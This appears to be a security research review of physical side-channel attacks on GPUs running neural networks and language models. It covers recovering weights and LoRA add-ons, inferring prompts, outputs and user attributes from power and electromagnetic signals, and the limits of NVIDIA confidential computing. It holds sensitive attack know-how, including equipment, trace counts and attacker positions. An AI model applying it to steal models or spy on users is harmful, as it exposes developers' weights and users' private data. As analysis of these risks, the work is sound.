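Recovering only the early layers could still help an attacker. In the noise-free simulations, an attacker who kept those layers and trained the rest needed less labeled data to match the original model than one starting from scratch. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the less data they needed.

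### Stealing only a fine-tuned add-on

The shortcut suggested in *Kraken*, stealing only the LoRA weights of a model with a public base, could avoid most of this work.

LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer computes

Wx + B(Ax)

An add-on for Llama 3.2 1B with common settings (rank 8, applied to the query and value matrices) has about 850,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the model's total. At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per weight, one machine would take about 10 years to recover the add-on and about 14,000 years to recover the whole model.

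A public base model also helps the attacker because they know most of the architecture and can run the base model on their own hardware to study its signals. If they know how the developer converted the weights to whole numbers, they may also know something about the weights before measuring anything. A common method scales each block of weights so that the largest lands at the end of the available range, so the attacker knows one value in the block but not its position.

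But six minutes per weight is far too optimistic for a language model on a desktop GPU. In the far-field test, Horvath and colleagues recovered one of three weights, and only by assuming they knew the seven other weights in the same sum. Those weights belonged to the base model's matrices, and neither paper reports recovering a weight from a LoRA add-on.

The model's depth also remains a problem. Developers usually adapt every block, and each block's input depends on the add-on weights in all the blocks before it. The thief would still have to recover the add-on weights in order through all 16 blocks of Llama 3.2 1B, with errors carrying over from one to the next. The base model would give them approximate inputs for every block, since an add-on often changes these only slightly, but it is unknown whether the approximations are good enough to predict individual bits.

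The developer may also have merged the add-on into the base model by calculating W + BA in advance to speed up inference. The GPU then never uses A and B separately, so the thief has to recover entries of the combined matrix and subtract the corresponding public entries of W. Because BA has low rank, a small share of its entries would in principle be enough to reconstruct the rest, but the adaptation may change many entries so little that rounding hides the difference.

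## What the signals reveal about inputs and outputs

An observer who knows only the size of a user's input knows much less than one who can read it. Between these two cases, an observer might count the tokens a language model generates, or find that the signal depends on the input without being able to work out what the input was.

| What an observer might learn | Shown on a GPU with a physical sensor? |
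|---|---|
| Size of the input | Yes, at the power cable of desktop cards |
| Number of generated tokens | Yes, by radio from one desktop card |
| That the signal depends on the input's values | Yes, in a leakage test on the same card |
| Content of the input or output | No |

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have recovered the content of an ordinary network's inputs or outputs from a GPU with a probe, a current sensor or an antenna. The closest result is a rough estimate of people's ages, based on power readings that the GPU reports through software.

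### Input size and number of tokens

Maia and colleagues found that the signal at the power cable varied with the size of the input. Their hyperparameter networks also estimated the input size of convolutional layers, which for a network's first layer is the size of the user's image. They trained on images of five sizes, from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. But a larger batch also makes each step longer, so an attacker who knows neither the image size nor the batch size could confuse a few large images with many small ones.

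Horvath and colleagues counted tokens in radio recordings of Llama 3.2 1B on the RTX 4090. The model makes one pass per token, and these passes were easy to see in traces of one to five tokens. The first pass always took longer than the others, which the researchers attribute partly to caching. It also has to process the whole prompt, so its duration might reveal something about the prompt's length, but they don't report testing this. Larger batches made the passes longer, though not in proportion to the number of inputs.

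### How input values affect the signal

Input values can change how much power a GPU consumes, although Maia and colleagues concluded from their traces that these values do not influence the signal. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU, and changed only the numbers in the matrices. Power consumption varied by up to 67% (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, 2022).

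That figure compares matrices of fixed values with matrices of random ones, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this research. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also varied how similar the numbers' bits were and where the numbers were placed in the matrix, and found that power use changed by nearly 40%.

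These contrasts are extreme. Two photographs passing through a trained network probably cause a much smaller difference in power, which a cheap sensor at the cable could easily miss. Maia and colleagues may therefore be right about ordinary inputs measured with their equipment, but a leakage test with thousands of recordings might still find an effect.

Horvath and colleagues ran such a test on their radio signal, comparing 50,000 traces of Llama's first layer recorded with either a fixed input or random inputs. They found large differences throughout the layer but did not recover any inputs. Their setup made leakage easy to detect because they changed every number in the input at once and filled the batch with 32 copies of the same input.

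### Estimating a user's age from GPU power

An input can also affect which operations the GPU runs. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to run for each token.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the ages of people whose comments a model had processed earlier (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*). The model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, keeps part of its record of a conversation in a fixed-size set of numbers called the recurrent state. The attacker does not see the comments or the model's replies.

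The attacker puts one private session in a batch with 15 copies of a public session and continues all 16 with the same public text. The 15 copies choose the same six experts, so if any other expert runs, the private session must have chosen it. The extra work is

Z = Σ |R \ A|

where R is the set of experts that the private session chooses, A is the set that the public session chooses, and |R \ A| is the number of experts in R but not in A. The sum runs over 40 layers and eight tokens. A batch of 16 public copies requires 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert computations, and replacing one copy with a private session added between 209 and 465.

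The extra groups make the job run longer, so the GPU's power drops later. The researchers repeated the work until this delay averaged about a second, long enough to see in power readings taken every 20 milliseconds. They measured the delay against four public sessions and used the four results to predict age.

The attack recovered no text, but its age predictor had an average error of 7.8 years on 60 synthetic authors held out from training, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age in the training data. In that run, only the recurrent state came from the private session. The error was 9.6 years in a more realistic run, in which the service kept everything it normally would.

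Fu and colleagues measured power with NVIDIA's monitoring software, but a current probe should be able to detect the same drop. The attacker would also have to get public sessions into the victim's batch and repeat the requests, which took more than five minutes per author in the first run.

Other attacks on GPUs come closer to recovering inputs and outputs but rely on software. *SparLeak* (2026) describes how to infer properties of prompts and recover generated tokens on a shared GPU from activity inside the chip, without measuring power or radiation. *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel* proposes leaking a neural network's results from NVIDIA Jetson boards by radio, but the attacker must first install a hostile network designed to do this.

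### Words recovered from a Raspberry Pi 5

In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues recovered words generated by a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the model used in the RTX 4090 experiments, but they ran it on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5. They held a near-field probe under the circuit board, directly below the processor, and fixed the clock at 1,500 MHz.

They targeted the last multiplication before the model chooses a token:

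z = Wh

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarizes the text so far. W is a matrix that anyone can download with the model, and z contains a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds, so each trace has 11.25 million samples.

In the main experiment, the researchers always prompted the model to output "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression." They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each frequency is over time, and trained an image classifier to recognize the word. It was right 97.2% of the time, while classifiers that worked on the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time. With 250 training traces per word, the spectrogram classifier still reached 89.0% accuracy.

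This classifier has to choose one of its 50 words even when the model generates something else. For their second attack, the researchers trained a network to estimate h from the trace and multiplied the estimate by W to score the whole vocabulary. On new traces of the same 50 words, the highest-scoring token was correct in 94.3% of cases. On 25 words that were not in the training data, the best version ranked the correct token among the top 100 in 67% of traces, with a median rank of 54, but almost never among the top five. An attacker might learn the general topic this way but could not read arbitrary text.

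The third attack reconstructs the prompt. The researchers collected 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states by running the public model in software, then trained another language model to write a prompt that matches a given hidden state. Given hidden states estimated from 1,024 traces, this second model wrote a prompt containing the right keyword 88.7% of the time.

That result is weaker than it sounds because every measured prompt used the same template, and the keyword in the prompt was also the word the model had to generate. An attacker who had recovered the output would already know the keyword. It is unclear whether the method works when the answer does not repeat the sensitive part of the prompt.

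The experiment was also easier than a real attack because the board sent an electrical signal that marked the right part of each recording, and the training and test traces came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues expect changes between recording sessions and in clock speed to make a real attack harder.

### Images recovered from other chips

Researchers have recovered images from hardware simpler than GPUs since at least 2018, when *I Know What You See* described doing so from an FPGA's power consumption. One version of the attack marks each pixel as light or dark depending on whether the power passes a threshold, which gives a silhouette. This worked on black-and-white handwritten digits, but a color photograph would lose much of its detail. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes recovering inputs from microcontrollers through power and timing.

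Batina and colleagues' single-trace attack on a microcontroller works because the network multiplies each pixel by many known weights, so one trace contains many measurements of the same pixel.

In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) list seven earlier studies that recovered inputs through physical side channels. Four used FPGAs, three used CPUs, and none used a GPU. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker often needs only a private attribute of the input, such as what kind of object a photograph shows. They predicted the category of an image from the electromagnetic signals of an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi 3.

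Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, call this semantic leakage. On another FPGA design, they identified which of ten categories an image belonged to 27% to 50% of the time, depending on the chip's configuration, compared with 10% for random guessing. A classifier trained on one configuration did little or no better than chance when tested on another, even though the neural network was the same.

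Fu and colleagues also recovered private facts from the power traces of an FPGA that read a language model's recurrent state. After averaging traces over many repeated reads, they identified one detail for 51 of 64 people and a secret word for 49. Guessing among the four options would get about 16 right in each case. The FPGA did its multiplications one after another at 10 MHz, whereas a GPU does many at once at a much higher clock speed.

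The Edge TPU is a closer comparison because, like a GPU, it computes in parallel. Pankner and colleagues trained a generative neural network to reconstruct input images from the chip's electromagnetic traces. Such a network can add plausible details that are not in the signal, so a convincing image may be inaccurate. The attacker also has to know what type of image to expect.

### What stands in the way on a GPU

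Alhalawani and colleagues name two obstacles to repeating their attack on a GPU: higher clock speeds and parallel work.

A faster chip gives an attacker fewer samples to record. The matrix W has about 263 million weights, or 525 megabytes at two bytes each. An RTX 4090 can read about a terabyte per second from its memory, so by a rough calculation it could finish the multiplication in half a millisecond. The radio that Horvath and colleagues used would record only about 2,000 samples in that time, compared with 11.25 million on the Raspberry Pi. It also covered a band of 2 MHz, while the useful signal on the Pi was spread between 0 and 150 MHz. A near-field probe and an oscilloscope would capture far more, but the attacker would have to get the probe under the card's cooling system.

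Parallel work makes it harder to isolate a single number, but it may not hide an input's general category. In the 2026 FPGA experiments, Liu and colleagues got their best result, 50.2%, from the configuration that did the most work at once, and only 26.6% from the one that spread the work over the most clock cycles. All the parallel units were processing the same image, so their combined signal still carried information about it.

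This advantage disappears when a batch mixes inputs from different users. In the leakage test on the RTX 4090, all 32 inputs were identical, so their effects on the signal added up. If only one of the 32 belonged to the target, and each input contributed equally, the effect would be 32 times smaller. Detecting it with the same confidence would take 32² = 1,024 times as many traces, or about 51 million instead of 50,000. The other users' inputs would add further noise. Counting tokens would also be less useful, because the GPU keeps running until the longest reply in the batch is finished.

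Warp timing also varies between traces, so Horvath and colleagues averaged each near-field trace over three to five cycles to gather the scattered signal. They could also use thousands of recordings to attack the weights, because the weights stay the same. Someone spying on a user may have only one recording and so, as Liu and colleagues point out, cannot average away the noise. The classifier Liu and colleagues built does not need traces aligned to the exact clock cycle, which makes classification more promising on a GPU than recovering an input number by number.

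The easiest target is probably someone running a language model on their own graphics card, because the batch contains only their prompt. Repeating the 50-word test on such a card, with a probe close to the chip, would show whether these obstacles can be overcome, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

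## Equipment, access and prior knowledge each attack needs

What an attacker can recover depends on how close they can get to the GPU, how long they can stay and what they already know about it. The table compares the main attacks. Its trace counts exclude the recordings that attackers make beforehand on a profiling device, which is their own copy of the target hardware.

| Attack | GPU | Secret recovered | Sensor and samples per second | Distance | Changes to the machine | Traces | Control over inputs | Profiling device |
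|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop cards, GTX 960 to Titan V | Architecture | Magnetic sensor, 47,000 | Millimeters from the power cable | Case opened | 1 | Known size, large batch | Same card and software |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | Layer types and sizes, read by eye | Radio, rate not reported | 2 m | None | 1 or a few | None | Same or similar card |
| *Peering Inside the Black Box* | RTX 3060 to 4060 Ti | Architecture | Radio, 8 million | Up to 6 m | None | 1 | None, but large batches | Same card, or one from the same series |
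| *BarraCUDA*, FP16 | Jetson Nano | Weights and biases in two layers | Near-field probe, 10 billion | On the board | Heat sink removed | Up to 20 million | Known | Same board |
| *BarraCUDA*, INT8 | Jetson Orin Nano | Weights in one layer | Near-field probe, 10 billion | On the board | Heat sink removed | Up to 3 million | Known; chosen for deeper layers | Same board |
| *Kraken*, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | Weights in one layer | Near-field probe, 20 billion | At the chip | Heat sink removed | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | Chosen | Same board |
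| *Kraken*, far field | RTX 4090 | One of three weights, given the seven beside it | Radio, 4 million | 1 m, through glass | None | 2 million | Known, each repeated 500 times | Not specified |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 | Model family, layers and attention heads | Power and temperature readings through software, 7 | Remote | None | 1, lasting two minutes | None | Same card |

An attacker can recover an architecture from a single recording, sometimes without touching the computer. Recovering weights takes a great many recordings of the GPU processing inputs the attacker knows. So far, weight recovery has worked only with a probe on an opened board, except in the RTX 4090 test, which assumed the attacker already knew most of the answer.

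### What each instrument can pick up

The magnetic sensor that Maia and colleagues used, a DRV425 from Texas Instruments, cost $3, not including the converter card that passes its readings to a computer. It takes 47,000 readings a second, so a GPU running at 1 GHz goes through about 21,000 clock cycles between readings. The sensor can show when a layer starts and stops, but not what happens in a single multiplication. It works anywhere along the power cable but must face the same way as during training, because turning it over reverses the sign of the signal.

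A radio lets the attacker measure from a distance. Both radio-based architecture attacks used a USRP B210, a software-defined radio that can tune up to 6 GHz. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao and colleagues connected it to either an omnidirectional antenna or a flat panel antenna 20 cm square. At 8 million samples a second, the radio takes one sample roughly every 300 cycles of a 2.5 GHz clock. This is much finer than the magnetic sensor's sampling but too coarse to separate individual cycles.

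A radio also covers only a narrow band, so the attacker has to know where to tune it. When Horvath and colleagues ran a language model with a batch of 128 on an RTX 4090, the monitoring software reported that the core clock had risen to 2,865 MHz, but they found almost no signal at that frequency. The signal that depended on the weights was still at 2,565 MHz. They used a different radio, the Ettus X310. They expect that measuring from farther away would require a specialized antenna because the core clock's signal is so weak.

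An attacker with a near-field probe and a fast oscilloscope can record what happens within a clock cycle. For *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues took 10 billion samples a second, or about 11 per cycle on the Jetson Nano. They needed at least 5 billion a second to see any leakage, and going up to 20 billion didn't improve the results.

Choosing and placing the probe takes some experimenting. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers found good spots both on the chip and between two capacitors in its power supply, and chose the capacitors because the probe was easier to position there. On the Orin Nano, the same probe picked up no GPU signal from the chip's surface but worked beside some nearby capacitors. A higher-frequency probe worked over the chip as well. *Kraken* narrowed the search by photographing the chip in infrared, which passes through silicon. The image showed 16 SMs, of which eight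 were active.

Each trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano had 400,000 samples, so 20 million traces would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per sample. Collecting them in ten days means recording about 23 traces a second continuously.

An industrial near-field probe from Langer cost more than $1,500 in 2021, according to Maia and colleagues, and needs additional equipment to operate. The oscilloscope costs much more. Horvath and colleagues used a radio for the RTX 4090 partly because the equipment for directly recording signals above 2 GHz is, in their words, "very expensive."

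### What the attacker has to know beforehand

An attacker who wants to recover the neural network's architecture mainly needs to know the GPU model and the software. For Maia and colleagues, the software details include the versions of the operating system, CUDA and the deep-learning framework.

An attacker who wants the weights also needs to know the order in which the GPU adds up the products. *BarraCUDA* reports that this order can change with the number format, the number of channels in a layer, and the GPU's memory and number of SMs. It says an attacker without a profiling device could try every possible intermediate value, but that this would take a long time.

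The attacker has to know the network's architecture before trying to recover its weights. But attacks that recover the architecture often get a few steps or hyperparameters wrong, and a wrong filter size would make the predictions wrong for that layer and every layer after it. Nobody seems to have recovered the architecture and then the weights of the same unknown network running on a GPU.

For a correlation attack, the attacker must know the exact numbers that enter the network after the software has resized and rescaled the image. Some attacks also require the attacker to set a few of those numbers to zero, which isn't possible with a language model. *Kraken* mentions using a laser to force the values inside the chip, but says this may be impractical. The laser would also require near-field access, which an attacker using an antenna from a distance doesn't have.

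Timing the recording was easier. For *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues set the oscilloscope to start when it detected the signal rise at the first layer, so the board didn't have to send a marker.

### Who could meet these requirements

A passer-by can only use a radio, so they can recover the network's architecture at most. They don't need access to the machine, and a recording takes a fraction of a second. Their main difficulty is that they can't control what the GPU is doing. It has to be running a network on a large batch as they walk past, preferably with no other busy GPU nearby.

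Even the limited weight test on the RTX 4090 would take far too long for a passer-by. At 35 traces a second, the rate *BarraCUDA* reached on the Orin Nano, recording 2 million traces would take about 16 hours. A neighbor could leave a radio receiver running behind a shared wall for that long, but they would also need the GPU to process thousands of known inputs hundreds of times each, which is realistic only if they can query the model.

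A technician can open the case and use a cheap sensor while the computer is on, because the sensor doesn't connect to the circuit. Preparation is probably the hardest part, since the technician has to find out which card and software versions the computer uses and train the attack on a matching system. They also need to know the input size, which is easy to find out if they can submit a query.

Xiao and colleagues imagine other insiders, such as a hospital employee who wants to copy a diagnostic model, or someone at a startup with a model on a production server. An insider who can log in to the server might simply copy the files, so a side channel is more useful to someone who can reach the hardware but not the data on it.

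A technician would find it hard to steal the weights unnoticed. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heat sink from a card like the RTX 4090 could easily damage it. Even with proper cooling equipment, the card might overheat and shut down during the attack.

A hosting operator, the company that runs the servers, has much less trouble with time and access. It knows which GPUs it has and can set one aside for profiling. It can often read a customer's model from memory, so it needs a side channel mainly when the customer uses confidential computing, which uses hardware protection to stop the operator's software from reading the workload. That protection may also hide the architecture, the software version and the inputs. If the customer sells access to the model, the operator can sign up as an ordinary user and send known inputs. Its hardest problem is then the size and complexity of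 the GPUs.

Maia and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company installs its model on a client's servers. The client can run any query while taking measurements at the power cable, so it could recover the architecture fairly easily.

The owner of an edge device is in the best position to steal a model's weights, and *BarraCUDA* assumes this attacker. The owner has plenty of time and can buy a similar board for profiling, but lacks both the computing power to recover millions of weights and a method that still works in the deeper layers.

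Supplying exact inputs could also be harder than in the laboratory. If the product is a camera, noise and small movements change the input values when the owner holds a picture in front of it, so the owner would probably have to replace the camera's signal with their own data.

Someone spying on a device's user has less freedom to handle the device than its owner does, but Alhalawani and colleagues point out that edge devices often operate in public places with little physical protection. Their probe required no changes to the Raspberry Pi.

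### Moving to data-center GPUs

The near-field attacks on weights targeted GPUs with one or eight SMs, while an H200 has 132. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues argue that their method could be extended to GPUs of this size, but they did not test this. An attacker would first locate all the SMs and scan each one with a probe. If the network were large enough to keep them all busy, the attacker could record them in parallel with several probes, at a cost that rises with the number of SMs.

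The number of probes would depend on how the software divides the work among SMs. In the small layer that *Kraken* attacked, every SM in use handled all the weights, so in theory one probe would be enough. In a larger layer, each SM may handle a different part of the weight matrix, and the researchers expect larger models to require probing more SMs.

In the worst case, an attacker would need a separate probe for every SM on an H200, which would require 33 four-channel oscilloscopes with one probe per channel. An attacker with a single probe could instead move it from one SM to the next, but if each position took a day, as on the Orin Nano, the recordings would take more than four months.

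Cooling is another obstacle. An external fan was enough to cool a Jetson board with its heat sink removed, but that board uses only roughly 10 watts. An H200 can use 600 watts or more, and its cooler sits where the probe would have to go. The attacker might be able to measure from the back of the circuit board, as Alhalawani and colleagues did on the Raspberry Pi, or at nearby capacitors, as in *BarraCUDA*. No one has published a test of either approach on a data-center GPU.

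Having several GPUs in one computer is less of a problem when the sensor is at the power cable. Maia and colleagues could separate the signals as long as the cables were more than 7 mm apart. But this works only for GPUs that have their own cable. The H200 NVL, the version Gargiulo and Kulp measured, is a card with a power connector. The H200 modules in many eight-GPU servers draw power through the board underneath, so an attacker would have to measure the current somewhere else.

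Data-center services also tend to combine requests from several customers in one batch. An attacker needs to know the inputs to predict the signal, but would know only their own. They could try to fill the batch by sending many requests at once, but they would have to pay for them, and the service might still mix in other customers' requests.

Large models often don't fit on one GPU. The operator may put different layers on different GPUs, so a sensor at one GPU misses the layers on the others. The operator may also split each weight matrix, so that every GPU computes part of every layer. In either case, an attacker who wants the whole model has to measure all the GPUs. Attacking the weights of a deep layer also requires first recovering the layers before it, including the parts on other GPUs.

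Getting a profiling device is probably a smaller problem. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU provided by Amodo Design, which has a setup of instrumented GPUs for AI security research called Side Channel Cloud. An attacker with access to a similar setup might not have to buy and modify an H200, but would still have to measure the victim's GPU.

### Power readings through software

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri and colleagues consider an attacker with no physical access to the GPU. A cloud provider can use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) to divide one data-center GPU among several customers. Each customer gets separate computing units and memory, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card. A customer can read these sensors with NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, without administrator rights, and may learn something about another customer's workload.

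The researchers tested this on an A40, a data-center GPU. They ran a transformer repeatedly for two minutes while recording power and temperature about seven times a second. That rate is far too slow to show individual layers during most inferences, but larger models draw more power and heat the card faster. The classifier learned to recognize these differences by training on 100 recordings of each model.

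Across eight published language models, the classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average, and about as often when another job was running on the GPU. Within two of the families, it identified the number of layers or attention heads every time. But those families had only four and two models, so the classifier was choosing from a short list of known designs. Unlike the radio attack ModelSpy, it could not reconstruct an unfamiliar design.

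Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, which made the recordings more uniform than an attacker could usually expect. A customer on a busy server could not arrange this, but the researchers argue that cooling wouldn't be necessary if the victim ran the same model continuously. The training and test recordings came from the same setup, so it's unclear how well the classifier would work on another A40.

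Unlike an attack with a probe or antenna, this one requires only an account on the same GPU, and the provider can block the readings in software. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. Disabling them would not stop an attacker with a current probe at the power cable.

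## Why confidential computing leaves these attacks open

Confidential computing lets a customer run a model on a computer without trusting the software that controls the computer. Ordinary encryption protects a model's file on disk and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator can then copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. According to NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?*, even administrators with full system privileges cannot access a model running in a TEE. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

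A side-channel attack doesn't need access to the GPU's memory. Even in confidential mode, the GPU has to compute with the unencrypted weights, so its current and electromagnetic fields vary with the computation. NVIDIA does not promise protection against someone who measures them. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on who controls physical access to the GPU.

### From the disk to the multiplication

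Suppose a developer rents a server with a Hopper GPU to run a language model whose weights are secret. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, so the hosting operator cannot read the copy on the server's disk. The key stays on a separate system called a key broker.

The server starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the operator's software. In a step called attestation, the virtual machine sends evidence to the key broker that its hardware and software are genuine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that the broker releases the model's decryption key only after checking this evidence. The virtual machine then decrypts the model inside its protected memory.

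The GPU cannot read that memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the weights reach the GPU. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU first agree on a new key. The driver encrypts the weights with this key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory whose contents the operator can read but not decrypt. The GPU copies the encrypted data over the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.

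On Hopper, the encryption ends at the GPU. Edgeless Systems, which develops confidential-computing software, describes everything after that as running in plaintext inside the GPU. The GPU keeps the weights in its own memory, which is in the same package as the processor. For each inference, it loads the weights into registers and multiplies them by the inputs.

| Where the weight is | Form | Signals that attacks on GPUs have used |
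|---|---|---|
| Server's disk | Encrypted with the developer's key | None |
| Virtual machine's memory | Encrypted by the CPU | None |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted with the key shared by driver and GPU | None |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Radio emissions that follow memory accesses and reveal the architecture |
| Registers and Tensor Cores | Plaintext | Near-field emissions that depend on the weights |

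The current in the power cable reflects the activity of the whole card, so it mixes signals from the last two rows.

The link encryption works well against someone who taps the wires. NVIDIA uses a standard method, AES-GCM, which combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits:

c = p ⊕ k

Here p is the plaintext, k is the stream and c is what travels over the link. The operation ⊕ flips each bit of p where k has a 1. The stream depends on the secret key and on a number that changes with every message. A four-bit weight of 3 (0011) might therefore cross the link as 1001 in one message, when k is 1010, and as 0100 in the next, when k is 0111. An attacker who recorded the encrypted weight a million times would get unrelated values, and averaging them would reveal nothing about the weight.

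Inside the GPU, the same weight has the same effect every time. If a register holds 0 and the GPU adds 3 × 5, the register changes from 0000 to 1111 and four bits flip. For a weight w, an input x and a previous total s, the number of flipped bits is

HD(s, s + wx)

where HD is the Hamming distance. The encryption key does not appear in this formula, so the attacker can average away noise and test guesses as on an unprotected GPU. They also get many more chances. If the model fits in GPU memory, each weight crosses the link once, when the virtual machine loads the model, but the GPU uses it again for every token.

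### Encrypting the GPU's memory would not be enough

If NVIDIA also encrypted the GPU's memory, the values traveling between the memory and the processor would look random, which would remove any signal that depends on them. But the GPU would still read and write the same amounts of data at the same times, so the radio attacks could still recover architectures from changes in memory activity. The processor would also have to decrypt each weight before multiplying by it, so the register signal would remain.

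NVIDIA acknowledges in *Confidential Computing for AI* that a computer must eventually decrypt data and models to process them. Some cryptographic methods avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them impractical for interactive models with billions of parameters.

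Confidential mode probably changes the GPU's signals very little. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and most programs run without code changes (NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*). Edgeless Systems attributes most of the overhead to encrypted communication between the virtual machine and the GPU. If so, the GPU runs almost the same functions in almost the same time, and a trace of one inference should look much the same. Recording the supply current of an H200 with confidential mode off and then on would test this.

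An attacker could also target the encryption itself. The GPU's encryption engines use a secret key whenever data crosses the link, and extracting such keys was the original purpose of power analysis. An attacker who recovered the key could decrypt any traffic they had recorded under it, including the weights, without having to target the network's multiplications. The key lasts only until the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, which limits how many traces the attacker can collect. It is an open question whether anyone could do this on a data-center GPU.

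### What attestation checks

Attestation is supposed to show a customer that a machine is safe before they send it secrets. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure for the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacturing and keeps only the matching public key. The customer's software sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a signed report that includes this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

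A verification service then checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates. It also compares the measurements in the report with reference values for that GPU model and driver version. If all these checks pass, the report came from a genuine GPU with the expected firmware.

A current probe around a power cable or an antenna across the room doesn't change any of the values checked during attestation. The customer also can't learn from attestation which building the GPU is in or who is standing beside it. NVIDIA has described confidential computing as a way to verify cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the infrastructure, which is true of the firmware and other software that attestation measures but too strong a claim about the whole room.

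Newer systems have many more parts to attest. For Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from its newest generation, NVIDIA has to verify dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as a single system, a problem it presented at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Even with all these devices attested, a customer still can't learn from the attestation who is near them.

### What NVIDIA promises to protect

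The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists threats for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. The threats in scope are software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to replay old data or reinstall old software. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope. Nertney gave the same list for Hopper two years earlier.

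The protection against basic physical attacks covers interposers, devices that sit on a connection such as the PCIe link and record what passes through. The white paper doesn't define sophisticated attacks. An attack that uses a near-field probe, a fast oscilloscope and millions of traces would surely qualify. An attack with the $3 magnetic sensor that Maia and colleagues held near a power cable is harder to classify. It takes less equipment than tapping a PCIe link, but it doesn't read a bus, so NVIDIA's stated goal does not cover it.

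Nertney and Mandakolathur's section on side-channel attacks covers access through other electronic routes. One is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the controller's access to customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a debugging connection.

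The white paper treats performance counters as a separate problem. These counters record how busy different parts of the GPU are, and the GPU disables them because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An attacker could also infer this with a current probe, which the GPU cannot disable.

These lists give little attention to on-package memory, which makes one kind of attack harder because no wires between the memory and the processor are exposed on the circuit board. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of unofficial notes by ksayid, puts opening the package and probing its memory out of scope because this is physically destructive. That reason doesn't apply to a sensor that picks up current or magnetic fields, since using one doesn't require opening the package.

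The main change from one generation to the next has been the number of encrypted connections.

| Generation | Connections between GPUs | Scale of protection | Position on physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Unencrypted in eight-GPU servers | One or eight GPUs | Interposers in scope, sophisticated attacks out |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Same as Hopper |
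| Rubin | Encrypted | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Not mentioned on the product page |

In 2023, Nertney named NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, as one that an attacker might tap, and wrote that the GPU must encrypt everything that enters or leaves it. But according to the 2025 version, Hopper GPUs in eight-GPU servers exchange data over NVLink without encryption. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. They can also encrypt traffic directly on the PCIe link when the CPU supports this, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary.

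According to VentureBeat, the Rubin rack encrypts every bus. NVIDIA says on its product page that the system also protects GPU execution, memory and registers. This may mean that the memory is encrypted or only that other software cannot read it, but the processor needs the plaintext in either case.

Outsiders have trouble determining how NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered and incomplete information. The researchers could modify only the driver's kernel module, because NVIDIA has not published the source code of the other components. They relied on informed guesses for the parts they could not test.

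Other companies and researchers draw similar boundaries. Intel still considers interposer attacks on its CPU enclaves out of scope (Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)). Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks without making this prominent. The claim that all physical attacks are excluded is too broad for NVIDIA, which promises protection against interposers, but the criticism about prominence is fair. NVIDIA's guide to confidential AI factories lists four risks that the system does not cover, such as bugs in the customer's own application, and none is physical. Forough and colleagues define side-channel resistance in terms of timing, caches, buses and similar signals inside the machine, leaving out power and electromagnetic radiation.

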